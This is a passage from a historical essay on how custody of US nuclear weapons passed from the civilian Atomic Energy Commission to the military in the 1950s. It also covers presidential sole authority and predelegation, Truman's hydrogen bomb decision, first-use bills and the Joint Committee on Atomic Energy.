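### Eisenhower's transfers

The new administration heard the old arguments put more bluntly. *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, a statement by the acting secretary of defense that closely matches the case the department's officials made in 1953, asserted that atomic weapons were "not basically different from other weapons". It argued that they were part of a system that also included aircraft, crews and plans, and that the department was responsible for the whole system. It said that divided custody duplicated facilities, forced two bureaucracies to coordinate at every level, and showed war plans to people who didn't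 need to see them. It predicted that these problems would worsen as the stockpile grew and came to include missiles, rockets and shells.

Warning time was an even bigger concern. In 1948 the danger of a surprise atomic attack was hypothetical, but by 1953 the Soviet Union had bombs and aircraft to carry them. The Commission estimated that a transfer order would reach its storage plants twelve minutes after the president acted. Defense officials replied that this assumed ideal conditions, and that a real emergency would require reaching many people in widely scattered places.

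On 20 June 1953 Eisenhower approved sending capsules to sites where the United States could decide alone, in practice Guam and ships, to match the assemblies already there. Complete weapons for Britain followed in 1954. That December he approved a general plan to disperse weapons to operating bases at home as well as overseas. The Joint Chiefs wanted commanders to have the bombs they would use in the first days of a war, and thought a scattered stockpile would be harder for an enemy to destroy.

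Eisenhower made one large exception in August 1955, when he decided that weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, would stay in Commission custody even at military bases. The Commission sent small detachments of civilians to the bases to look after these weapons. Except under the plan for emergency transfers, nobody could put a capsule into one of them unless the civilian custodian approved and was present.

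This system of split custody lasted less than four years, and its difficulties show how the earlier arrangement came apart:

- Civilian custodians had to accompany capsules on supply ships. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, complained that a civilian aboard, however well disguised, could reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying.
- A commander who expected an attack might need to get his bombers off the ground. Under the rules he could load the bombs but not the capsules, so the aircraft would have to land again before they could strike.
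- The custodians depended largely on military communications, even for the order telling them to hand the weapons over.
- A practice alert in June 1955 had revealed potentially serious delays in authorising transfers and notifying the people who had to make them.

The Atomic Energy Commission and Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons* (1956), signed on 4 May, dealt with the delays by making the release of the Commission's finished weapons automatic in a "defense emergency". This could be a major attack on American or allied forces by the Soviet Union, China or their allies, or any overt attack on the United States, once a senior commander had confirmed it. Seven named commanders could declare such an emergency. The local officer would then give the Commission's custodian a signed certificate with a code word, and the custodian had to release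 the weapons immediately. For an air-defence alert, the certificate needed no code word. The president and the Commission's chairman would receive a report that the transfer had begun, and the military would return the weapons when the emergency was over.

The memorandum concerned only possession of the bombs, but it let a commander start their transfer to the military without asking the president. Eisenhower had approved the new procedure in advance, whereas Truman had expected in 1948 to decide for himself when the military should receive them.

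Military officers soon replaced the civilian custodians. In June 1956 the Commission agreed to withdraw the civilians from ships, aircraft and vehicles and let officers act on its behalf. From February 1957 officers also acted for the Commission as custodians of high-yield weapons at every dispersed site. An officer who held a bomb for the Commission was legally its agent, but he also belonged to the service that wanted to use the bomb.

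In January 1959 Eisenhower approved transferring all dispersed weapons, including the largest, to the Department of Defense, and he gave the order on 26 February. The Commission kept only the Joint Chiefs' general reserve at its storage sites. A revised memorandum of 1960 ended the automatic release of these remaining weapons and let the Joint Chiefs order their release after an emergency was declared. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense dates "final custody", the last stage of the dispute, to 1966 and 1967.

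The figures below count weapons at the end of June each year, when the government's financial year closed. The public copy of the Pentagon's history omits the split between the two agencies, but Wellerstein and Kelly (2018) point out in *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* that the government released some of the missing custody tables in another study.

| Year | Commission | Armed forces | Military share |
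|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1950 | 298 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1952 | 823 | 9 | 1% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The figures for 1957 and 1958 probably overstate how many weapons the Commission itself held, because its total presumably includes the high-yield weapons that military officers were holding for it. Wellerstein puts the 1961 stockpile at about 18,000 weapons, with 90 per cent under military control.

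### Sealed weapons

By the late 1950s, newer weapons with sealed pits were also replacing those with separable capsules. The factory built the nuclear core permanently into a sealed-pit weapon, so the Commission could no longer keep the core in a vault while the armed forces held the rest. The dispersal plan for 1959 assigned these weapons to air defence and anti-submarine work, where crews might have only minutes to act and no time to fetch a capsule.

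Engineering does not explain the end of civilian custody very well, because presidents had chosen to move weapons to the military before sealed pits made the change very difficult to reverse. The military share had passed a third by 1955, while separable capsules were still in general use and Eisenhower was transferring them along with the assemblies. Wellerstein also argues that designers could have built weapons to suit civilian custody if it had been the government's first concern. They were instead working for customers who wanted weapons ready at once.

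The Commission had also changed. Lilienthal believed that a new agency's first years would determine how much power it had later, and he thought the military far too eager to use the bomb. His successors fought less hard for custody of the weapons, either because they trusted the armed forces more or because they thought custody no longer mattered much.

### Assertive and delegative control

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the problem that worried both sides the "always/never" dilemma. A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never to go off otherwise. Measures that help with one goal often hurt the other. A capsule in a distant vault is safe from a reckless officer, but it may arrive too late after a surprise attack.

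In what Feaver calls an assertive system, which gives priority to "never", political leaders keep the means of using the weapons away from the people who would deliver them, and accept that some weapons may not be ready in time. In a delegative system, which gives priority to "always", commanders hold usable weapons, and leaders rely on discipline and orders to prevent unauthorised use. According to *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, states move back and forth between the two as their fear of surprise attack changes.

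Feaver's *Guarding the guardians* applies this scheme to the custody dispute. It dates the first test of assertive control to 1948–49, the breach of that control to 1950–52 and the change to delegative control to 1953–58. The breach can be dated this early because the agreed concepts had accepted military custody in principle by 1952, although the armed forces then had only nine complete weapons. Eisenhower's later transfers mostly applied those concepts.

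More surprisingly, Feaver calls the next period, 1959 to 1962, a resurgence of assertive control, although the Commission lost nearly everything it still had in those years. Both were possible because assertive control does not require civilians to hold the bombs. The military can store a weapon that it cannot use without something the political leadership holds, and coded locks later made this possible. Civilian custody was one way of preventing unauthorised use, but it was rather cumbersome once there were thousands of weapons.

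### Did civilian custody fail?

McMahon's supporters had wanted civilians to hold the bombs, but by 1959, thirteen years after the Act, the armed forces held most of them. The Commission's custody also did nothing to keep the stockpile small, since the Commission made all 12,305 weapons that existed by then.

The best defence of civilian custody is that it lasted through the years when losing it would have been most dangerous. From 1947 to 1953 the United States went through the Berlin blockade, the first Soviet atomic test and most of the Korean War. For much of that time it could have used atomic bombs with little fear of atomic retaliation, and the armed forces had at most nine complete weapons. Wellerstein suspects that a more cavalier attitude in those years could have been disastrous, particularly over Soviet actions in Europe and Chinese actions in Asia. He thinks Truman and Lilienthal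 were right to treat the bomb as something special.

There are reasons to doubt that civilian custody was the main constraint on the military. In 1948, the main obstacles to a rapid attack were the complexity of the bombs and the shortage of teams to assemble them. A quick transfer of custody would not have removed either. General George Kenney, the head of Strategic Air Command, calculated that spring that a single bomb carrier would need up to five days to take off and a full bomber group up to thirty days to attack. The ratio of soldiers to civilians at the storage sites also suggests that the Commission could not have stopped the armed forces from taking the weapons.

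Still, the barrier had a practical effect. In 1950, an officer who wanted to use a bomb could not lawfully obtain a capsule without an order from Truman, and he would have needed many other people's help to take one by force. Custody also added a step between having a war plan and carrying it out. Military planners could not assume that the president would release the bombs. Their repeated complaints about this are some evidence that the restriction worked.

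The defence therefore holds for a narrower claim than McMahon's supporters made in 1946. For about seven years, civilian custody helped ensure that the armed forces could not use atomic weapons on their own initiative. It did not constrain the president in the same way. Truman chose to keep the bombs from Forrestal in 1948, and in 1951 he gave nine to the Air Force without asking the Commission.

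## Did civilian control limit the president?

Truman kept the bomb from the armed forces by reserving the decision to use it for himself. Civilian control therefore gave the presidency more power, and the 1946 Act gave nobody outside Congress the right to overrule him on that decision. By 1952 it was settled policy, though never law, that only the president could order a nuclear attack. He also made the final decision on which weapons to build. In January 1950 he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, although the General Advisory Committee and three of the five commissioners had advised against it.

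### How the decision to use the bomb became the president's

Truman had much less control over the first two bombs. Groves wrote the strike order of 25 July 1945, Secretary of War Stimson approved it, and Truman signed nothing. The order, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, allowed the air force to drop further bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff", so the attack on Nagasaki needed no new decision from the president. According to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, it is unclear whether he understood that two bombs would fall so close together.

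On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves wrote to General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, that a third bomb would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied on the memorandum that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible, and did not like killing "all those kids".

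The new rule, the first presidential limit on the bomb, depended at first on officers being careful. Groves and Marshall agreed to delay shipping the third bomb until noon on 13 August, to give Japan time to surrender. *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (George C. Marshall Foundation, 2023) recounts that the deadline passed with no word from Japan, and Groves could reach neither Marshall nor Stimson. Groves, who later opposed civilian custody, decided to hold back the fissionable material anyway and admitted that he was exceeding his instructions.

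Because atomic weapons were in civilian custody after the war, nobody had to settle who could order an attack. In early 1946, while planning a strategic strike force, General Hoyt Vandenberg wrote that the decision would come from a very high level, "probably" the president. In May 1948, Army Secretary Royall asked for a clear answer. He thought the decision might belong to the Joint Chiefs of Staff acting on their own initiative, to the president, or to some other official. The State Department noted that the question had never officially come before it.

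The National Security Council, a committee of senior officials that Congress had created in 1947 to advise the president, answered Royall that September in a paper known as NSC 30. NSC 30 left the decision to the president, to make "when he considers such decision to be required". It came closest to giving a reason when it said that choosing targets called for political as well as military judgement. Most of the paper was about whether the government should decide in advance if and when it would use the bomb. The council advised against this because officials could not foresee the circumstances, and because the Soviet Union should never have the slightest reason to think that the United States might hold back.

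The council also wanted to avoid a public debate, which might confront Americans with a moral question before they understood what it meant for their security. The council thought that if the public was to decide at all, it should do so in "an actual emergency", which is when a government has the least time to ask. George Allen supported the paper, but in his *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* (Allen, 1948), he warned that public opinion might force a reluctant president to use the bomb, because Americans would refuse to accept casualties that a shorter war could prevent.

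Britain had once held the only outside veto over American use of the bomb. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither country could use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. A new arrangement cancelled the agreement in January 1948. After that, British influence on the American decision rested mainly on air bases in Britain, and in January 1952 the two governments reaffirmed that using those bases in an emergency would be a joint decision.

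### What the White House meant by "by law"

The public first heard the rule stated plainly because Truman had explained it badly. On 30 November 1950, as Chinese troops drove United Nations forces back in Korea, he told reporters that the United States would take whatever steps were necessary. When a reporter asked whether that included the atomic bomb, he answered that it included "every weapon that we have" and that its use had always been under active consideration (*The President's News Conference*, Truman, 1950). He added that he did not want to see it used, because it killed innocent people. He also said that the military would have to decide on targets, and that the commander in the field would have charge of the weapons, "as he always has".

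Truman's remark sounded as though General Douglas MacArthur, who was commanding in Korea, could choose to drop the bomb. The White House issued a correction later that day, stating that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb", and that he had not done so. A newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past attributed the correction to Truman's senior foreign policy advisers, who feared that people would think an atomic attack on China was imminent. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days. He obtained only a statement that Truman desired to keep him informed, whereas in 1945 Britain had been entitled to give or refuse consent.

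The White House's correction was wrong about the law, and *The President and the Bomb* suggests that it stretched the custody clause of the 1946 Act. The error matters because Congress could have debated and amended a law. Truman's authority rested instead on an order he gave in 1945, a secret paper he tacitly approved, and his continued refusal to hand over the weapons.

Officials soon repeated the claim in secret. The National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) stated that the law gave the president the power to decide, and set out whose advice he should have. A proposal to use the bomb would start with the Joint Chiefs or go to them first. The president would then meet them together with the secretaries of defense and state and the Commission's chairman, which gave the Commission a voice but no veto. Congress had a weaker position.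 The staff thought Congress would declare war first if time and circumstances permitted, but their formal conclusions called only for consulting congressional leaders, "time permitting". In a surprise attack, the president would act as commander in chief and speak to Congress as soon as he could.

### Eisenhower's advance authorisations

To prepare for a Soviet attack that killed him or cut him off from his commanders, Eisenhower authorised some of them in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice known as predelegation. According to Burr (2001), he began in the mid-1950s with the air defence of the United States. His advisers set out the principle in the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy*, under which the president would decide on any advance authorisation.

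A February 1957 draft, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), shows how Eisenhower might limit commanders' use of this authority. They could use only the size and number of weapons necessary, and only against necessary military targets, and they had to report to the president immediately afterwards. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions. These instructions, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, mainly covered a nuclear attack on the United States in which immediate communications had become "impossible between the president and responsible officials".

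Commanders received more detailed versions, which the government has released only with long deletions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covered the case in which an attack had occurred and the head of the bomber force could not reach the Joint Chiefs. It required him to confirm the attack by procedures the president had approved. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the Atlantic commander to warn the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

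These safeguards were weaker where radio links failed for ordinary reasons. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the Pacific command as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later reported that its headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of nearly every day. He said that the commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had given a similar authority to subordinates, who regularly lost contact with Hawaii. If he was right, officers whom the president had never chosen could have started a nuclear attack if a false alarm had come during a radio outage.

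Predelegation did not reduce the president's formal authority, since every commander would have been acting on his orders. But Eisenhower was also handing over custody of the weapons in the same years, so some commanders had both the weapons and conditional permission to use them. Very few people outside the government knew. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) provided the first documentary proof nearly forty years later. The instructions appear to have continued under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Later presidents narrowed them and put more effort into preventing unauthorised use, although unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some elements remained.

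The American president still has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. *The President and the Bomb* defines this as a rule that every lawful order must ultimately come from the president, and that nobody else has to agree. The president can consult advisers, delegate the authority in advance, or lose it to a successor through death or incapacity. The secretary of defense cannot veto an order, although many people believe he must confirm it. Officers may refuse an unlawful order, as retired general Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2017. He was much less clear about what would happen if the president insisted.

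### The advice on the hydrogen bomb

The 1946 Act did not cover the authority to use atomic weapons, so it is perhaps unfair to judge the Act's system on that issue. But building a new kind of weapon was the Commission's central business, and the Act had created several bodies to advise on it.

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Commissioner Lewis Strauss then urged his colleagues to pursue a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which scientists at Los Alamos had first considered during the war and called the "super". An ordinary atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its atoms fused and released energy. The designers expected to need some tritium, an even heavier form that ignites more easily, to start the fusion. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make a larger explosion, so the only practical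 limit on the bomb's power was the size and weight that could be carried.

The Commission asked the General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October, chaired by Oppenheimer, and heard from the State Department, the Commission's intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Their report, reprinted in *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949), shows that they were not opposed to nuclear weapons. It began by recommending more study of how to increase the output of fissionable material and greater efforts to develop battlefield atomic weapons.

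No committee member would endorse the super as a high priority. The committee thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but said that only a test would show whether a design worked. The explosion would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and devastate 20 to 100 times the area, which was much too large for most military targets. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that using the weapon would mean slaughtering a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They recommended an unconditional commitment never to produce it.

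They also thought that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building the weapon, and that the United States could retaliate for a Soviet attack with its large stock of atomic bombs. Giving up the weapon, they thought, might set an example and limit "the totality of war". Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon at least as strongly, calling it "an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that even without inspectors, the United States would probably detect a test by a country that broke its promise.

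The five commissioners split three to two on the hydrogen bomb. In their memorandum to Truman of 9 November, printed in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), they explained that the Commission ordinarily decided on new types of weapon itself, after consulting the Department of Defense. They thought this one was so destructive that it was their duty to bring the question to him. They were probably right, and the Act required his consent for weapons work anyway. Still, the agency that Congress had created to control atomic energy was asking the president to make the most important decision in its history.

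Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the super "at this time". Lilienthal argued that it would add little to American strength and would convince much of the world that the country was resigned to war. Smyth argued that a decision to wait was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean replied that a public renunciation would leave the Soviet Union with a potential monopoly. Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control first, and to develop the weapon only if that failed and the military agreed. So in early November even the minority did not recommend starting immediately. Strauss soon became more impatient and wrote separately to Truman on 25 November (*Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss, 1949).

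### The pressure to go ahead

The strongest pressure came from McMahon, the senator who had led the campaign for civilian control and now chaired the Joint Committee. In a letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, he accused opponents of the super of being so horrified that they had "lost contact with common sense and reality". His best argument was that they contradicted themselves by calling the super uniquely terrible while claiming that ordinary atomic bombs could do the same military job. By his figures, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one super might destroy.

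McMahon also saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many small ones that killed as many people, and compared the super with the wartime bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo. He considered a paper pledge without inspection a retreat from everything the United States had demanded in arms control talks since 1946. If the Soviet Union got the weapon first, he wrote, catastrophe was "all but certain". He did not really answer Smyth's point about reversibility, or the advisers' claim that an American programme would not stop a Soviet one. But his letter shifted the burden of proof to Truman, who would have to explain why he was willing to let the Soviet Union have a weapon that the United States lacked.

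The Joint Chiefs of Staff held much the same view, and called it intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb. They did not need the Military Liaison Committee's right of appeal, because Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, sent their views straight to Truman in January 1950. Truman said that the memorandum made a lot of sense. The matter was no longer secret by then, since Senator Edwin Johnson, the Senate sponsor of the May–Johnson bill, had talked about the weapon on television in November 1949.

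Truman had by then referred the question to a special committee of the National Security Council with three members: Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman; Louis Johnson; and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state. It rarely met in full, partly because Acheson and Johnson got on badly. The Commission's majority had three of its five votes, but Lilienthal was only one of three on the special committee, and the other two came to favour going ahead. The General Advisory Committee, whose members had confirmed their views in December, had no seat on the special committee.

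On 31 January 1950 the three men agreed to recommend finding out whether the weapon was feasible. Lilienthal signed the recommendation with grave reservations, because he first wanted a review of the country's whole reliance on atomic weapons. They then met Truman for seven minutes, by Lilienthal's account. When Lilienthal began to explain his objections, Truman cut him short, saying there had been so much talk in Congress and elsewhere that he had no real choice. According to R. Gordon Arneson, Acheson's adviser on atomic energy, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and, when told they could, said the United States would go ahead.

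Truman announced the decision that day in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). He described it as part of his responsibility as commander in chief, and as a direction to the Commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons". In a private letter to Lilienthal, catalogued as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), he directed the Commission and the Department of Defense to set the scale and pace of the work jointly, and barred officials from releasing more information about it without his approval. The commissioners, the advisers and McMahon had all wanted the president to open the subject to public discussion, though they had disagreed about almost everything else.

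Formally, Truman had ordered only a feasibility study. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes the officials who recommended a wider policy review on the same day, and who asked whether such a study would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions" that would follow a successful test. The study largely did prejudge them. The letter had also directed the two agencies to develop the bomb's casing and the aircraft to carry it at the same time, according to *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, a later memorandum by William Foster, the acting secretary of defense. In March Truman approved preparations for production. The first full test took place in November 1952, well within the advisers' five years, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

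The Act's advisers were a weak check on Truman. They informed him promptly and with unusual frankness, but they could not delay him or make him answer their arguments. Those who dissented were also vulnerable later. In December 1953 Nichols, by then the Commission's general manager, sent Oppenheimer a list of security charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners withdrew his clearance in June 1954 by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting. The majority based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations and denied punishing his opinions, but nearly all scientists must have seen the decision as a warning.

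Truman did face limits, but they made it harder to refuse the weapon than to approve it. He could approve it in seven minutes. To refuse, he would have had to resist the Joint Chiefs, the chairman of the Joint Committee, two of his senior cabinet members and probably the public. Allen had expected the same kind of pressure over the use of the bomb.

### Wills and Scarry

The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the atomic bomb permanently changed the American presidency. In his account, the Manhattan Project became the model for what followed because the executive had spent vast sums on a secret project, with hardly anyone in Congress knowing its purpose, and had succeeded. Once the president alone could order the bomb's use, the country always had to be ready for him to act, and this became the justification for secrecy, intelligence agencies and war without a declaration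 by Congress. Wills particularly objects to treating the president as commander in chief of the whole nation, when the Constitution makes him commander of its armed forces.

Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement and NSC 30 both fit Wills's argument. In the announcement, Truman invoked his title as commander in chief to give orders to a civilian agency, although the 1946 Act already let him direct the Commission's weapons work. Wills's larger claim, that the bomb expanded presidential power generally, is harder to establish, because two world wars, the New Deal and a large standing army would have strengthened the office even if the bomb had failed. The record supports him best on nuclear weapons themselves, where Congress left a gap in the law and presidents filled it in secret.

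Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democratic government because they allow one person to kill millions of people without anyone's consent. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which forces the country's representatives to deliberate in public. A conventional war also needs the consent of soldiers, who can refuse to fight in large numbers and sometimes have. She reads the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as another way of spreading military power across the population. Because nuclear weapons bypass these checks, Scarry concludes that the country should get rid of the weapons; adding another official to the chain of command would not solve the basic problem.

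The early atomic bombs partly support Scarry's argument and partly complicate it. In 1948 a nuclear attack needed civilian custodians, large assembly teams and days of preparation, so many people would have had a chance to object. Sealed weapons on alert missiles later removed the need for most of these people. This suggests that the number of people needed to use a weapon depends on design and policy as well as on the weapon's power. Scarry could fairly reply that even in 1948 nobody had asked these people for their consent, and that the military's requests were meant to reduce their number.

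### Speed, restraint and Truman's wishes

Defenders of sole authority usually argue first that the president may have to decide quickly. A missile can travel from Russia to the United States in about half an hour, and one fired from a submarine may take much less. Congress could not assemble in that time, and an enemy who knew that several people had to agree might try to kill one of them. The staff study of 1952 made the same case when bombers were the threat. This is a good argument for letting the president respond to a nuclear attack alone, but it does little to justify his power to start a nuclear war, since he would be choosing the moment himself.

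Another defence is that presidents have behaved well. None has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, despite several wars and serious crises. Truman did not use one in Korea when his forces were retreating. According to The New York Sun, Eisenhower overruled some commanders in the summer of 1958 and ordered them not to use nuclear weapons against China if it blockaded the Taiwan Strait. In both cases the president was more cautious than at least some of the officers under him. This is evidence that presidential control is safer than military control. It is weaker evidence that the system would be safe under a president who wanted to use the weapons, because it has not yet had to deal with one. It also doesn't answer Scarry's objection that nobody should have such power, however well he uses it.

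Wellerstein (2025) gives the restraint argument a historical basis in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, which presents Truman as wanting above all never to use the bomb again and keeping the decision for himself for that reason. Truman told the commissioners in 1948 that he did not want to have to use atomic bombs again, "ever". When Lilienthal assured him that the Commission felt the same, Truman answered that this was why he believed in a civilian commission. On this view, sole authority began as a way to prevent nuclear attacks and only later, somewhat by accident, came to be associated with a president who could launch one in minutes.

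Much of this evidence comes from Lilienthal's diary, and Truman talked differently to other people. He said publicly in April 1949 that he "would not hesitate" to use the bomb again if the welfare of the United States and the world's democracies required it, and he told military leaders much the same in private. But a president who hopes to deter an enemy has to say such things, and Truman's actions on custody and in Korea fit better with what he told Lilienthal. The account is persuasive about Truman's motives, but it also shows that they offer little protection now, because every successor inherited the rule he built around his own reluctance without inheriting the reluctance.

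### Proposals to limit first use

Members of Congress have tried to separate the power to retaliate from the power to strike first, two powers that the argument from speed does not distinguish. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act in 2016 and have reintroduced it several times. It would let the president answer a nuclear attack but require a declaration of war expressly authorising the use of nuclear weapons before he could strike first. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith have proposed a shorter bill, the No First Use Act, which would make it American policy never to use nuclear weapons first. Congress has passed neither bill.

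The main objection to the bills is similar to the one in NSC 30. The United States has long promised to defend allies who might be losing a conventional war, and an enemy might doubt that promise if it knew that Congress had to vote first. Supporters of the bills think threats to strike first were never very believable, and that a president's freedom to carry them out makes a frightened enemy more likely to shoot early. Neither side can show that it is right, because the record contains no nuclear war.

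Some opponents also believe that Congress cannot constitutionally restrict the commander in chief in this way. A court would probably not settle the matter before the weapons landed. In practice, a law would affect the officers who received the order. At present, they would have to decide for themselves whether a first strike was lawful, with very little time and a president telling them it was. Under the Markey–Lieu bill, they would only have to know whether Congress had voted to authorize it.

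## Did the Joint Committee check the executive?

Presidents made the main decisions about custody and use without asking Congress, but the 1946 Act had created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was strong enough to object. The committee had the legal right to know what the Commission was doing, and over thirty years it forced the executive to change course several times. It used its power more often to expand the atomic programme than to restrain it.

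### What made the committee unusual

Most joint committees of Congress have been temporary and could only study a subject and report on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the Joint Committee was the only permanent one in modern times that could send bills to the floor. It decided by a simple majority of its 18 members, without needing separate majorities of senators and representatives, and then gave both chambers the same bill and report. If the chambers still passed different versions, members of the Joint Committee also negotiated the settlement. Only four of the Commission's annual authorisation bills needed such negotiations between 1958 and 1977.

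The committee also had a large staff for its time, usually about 20 people. Congress had just limited most standing committees to four professional and six clerical employees, but the Joint Committee had no such limit. Members could keep their other committee seats, so senior politicians were glad to serve and often stayed for many years.

The Joint Committee's legal powers grew. In 1954 Congress required the Department of Defense, which the 1946 Act had left out, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" as well, and required all other agencies to answer its questions about their atomic work. The same law made the Commission seek authorisation from Congress for new construction and land purchases. By 1963 the Commission needed authorisation for everything it did. The Joint Committee wrote the authorisation bills, so officials had to defend their plans to it every year.

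The committee also gained time to object before the executive acted. From 1951 the Commission had to submit any proposed exchange of restricted atomic data with another country to the committee and wait 30 days while Congress was in session. Congress later added similar rules for cooperation agreements, long-term electricity contracts and some other decisions. In 1958 it set a 60-day wait for military agreements with allies and let the two chambers block an agreement by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature.

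Power Magazine describes this "legislative veto" as a power that let the committee nullify executive actions. Formally, it was usually weaker, because the committee only received notice of a proposal and a chance to rouse Congress against it. But Congress usually followed the committee when its members agreed with one another, so officials had good reason to give way before a vote.

### The attacks on Lilienthal

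The committee's first major task was the confirmation of the original commissioners. Only its senators could formally take part, because the Constitution lets only the Senate confirm appointments. Truman had named Lilienthal and his four colleagues in late 1946, while Congress was away, and they were already running the programme when the hearings opened in January 1947.

The main attack on Lilienthal came from outside the committee. Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee had fought him for years over jobs at the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power agency Lilienthal had chaired. McKellar suggested that Lilienthal was sympathetic to communism and questioned him about where his parents were born. Lilienthal answered with an unprepared speech on individual dignity and the danger of ruining people by rumour, which won him much public support.

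The committee's senators approved Lilienthal by eight votes to one, with John Bricker of Ohio opposed. Robert Taft, one of the most powerful Republicans in the Senate, argued that Lilienthal was too soft on communism, but Vandenberg defended him and the Senate confirmed him on 9 April by 50 votes to 31. In this case the committee protected the Commission from the rest of Congress. But the Republicans did not trust Lilienthal for long. When Truman proposed a full five-year term for him in 1948, they responded with a short extension, hoping to have a Republican president before it ran out.

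Senator Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa, who had chaired the committee in 1947 and 1948, turned against Lilienthal in May 1949, accusing him of "incredible mismanagement" and calling for his resignation. His evidence included a bottle of enriched uranium missing from the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, a Commission fellowship for an openly communist student, and a shipment of radioactive iron to a Norwegian research laboratory. He also complained about construction costs and staff turnover.

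Lilienthal asked for a full public investigation, and McMahon, again chairman, held hearings that summer. The Argonne laboratory had recovered most of the missing uranium from its waste. The student was doing unclassified work and had no access to secrets, and the isotopes sent to Norway were useless for making a bomb. In October the committee's Democratic majority rejected the charge of mismanagement, but Republican members dissented.

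The inquiry showed that Congress could examine a secret agency publicly and in considerable detail. But it probably made the Commission more cautious about minor security risks without making it more accountable for its main decisions. Congress soon required loyalty investigations even for fellows doing unclassified research. Officials debated the harder choice about the hydrogen bomb in secret that autumn.

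### More weapons, submarines and reactors

The Congressional Research Service describes the committee as fairly passive until late 1949, when it began pressing a willing but cautious Commission to expand. McMahon was only one of several people urging Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, so admirers who credit the committee with that decision go too far.

The committee's support for naval reactors probably made more difference. Hyman Rickover ran the nuclear submarine programme from posts in both the Navy and the Commission, and many senior naval officers disliked him and his methods. The committee backed him, and one scholar credited it with saving the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, from the hostility of the Navy's leadership. Congress overruled part of the military in this case, but it did so to support a military project.

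By the mid-1950s the committee was also pushing for civilian power stations and more plutonium. The footnotes to a paper by its staff director, James Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, show how it advanced one large project. Congress first authorised $3 million to design a new production reactor, and the next year it authorised $145 million to build one at Hanford that could be converted to produce electricity as well. From 1957, according to the Congressional Research Service, the committee used authorisation bills like these to start projects that the executive opposed.

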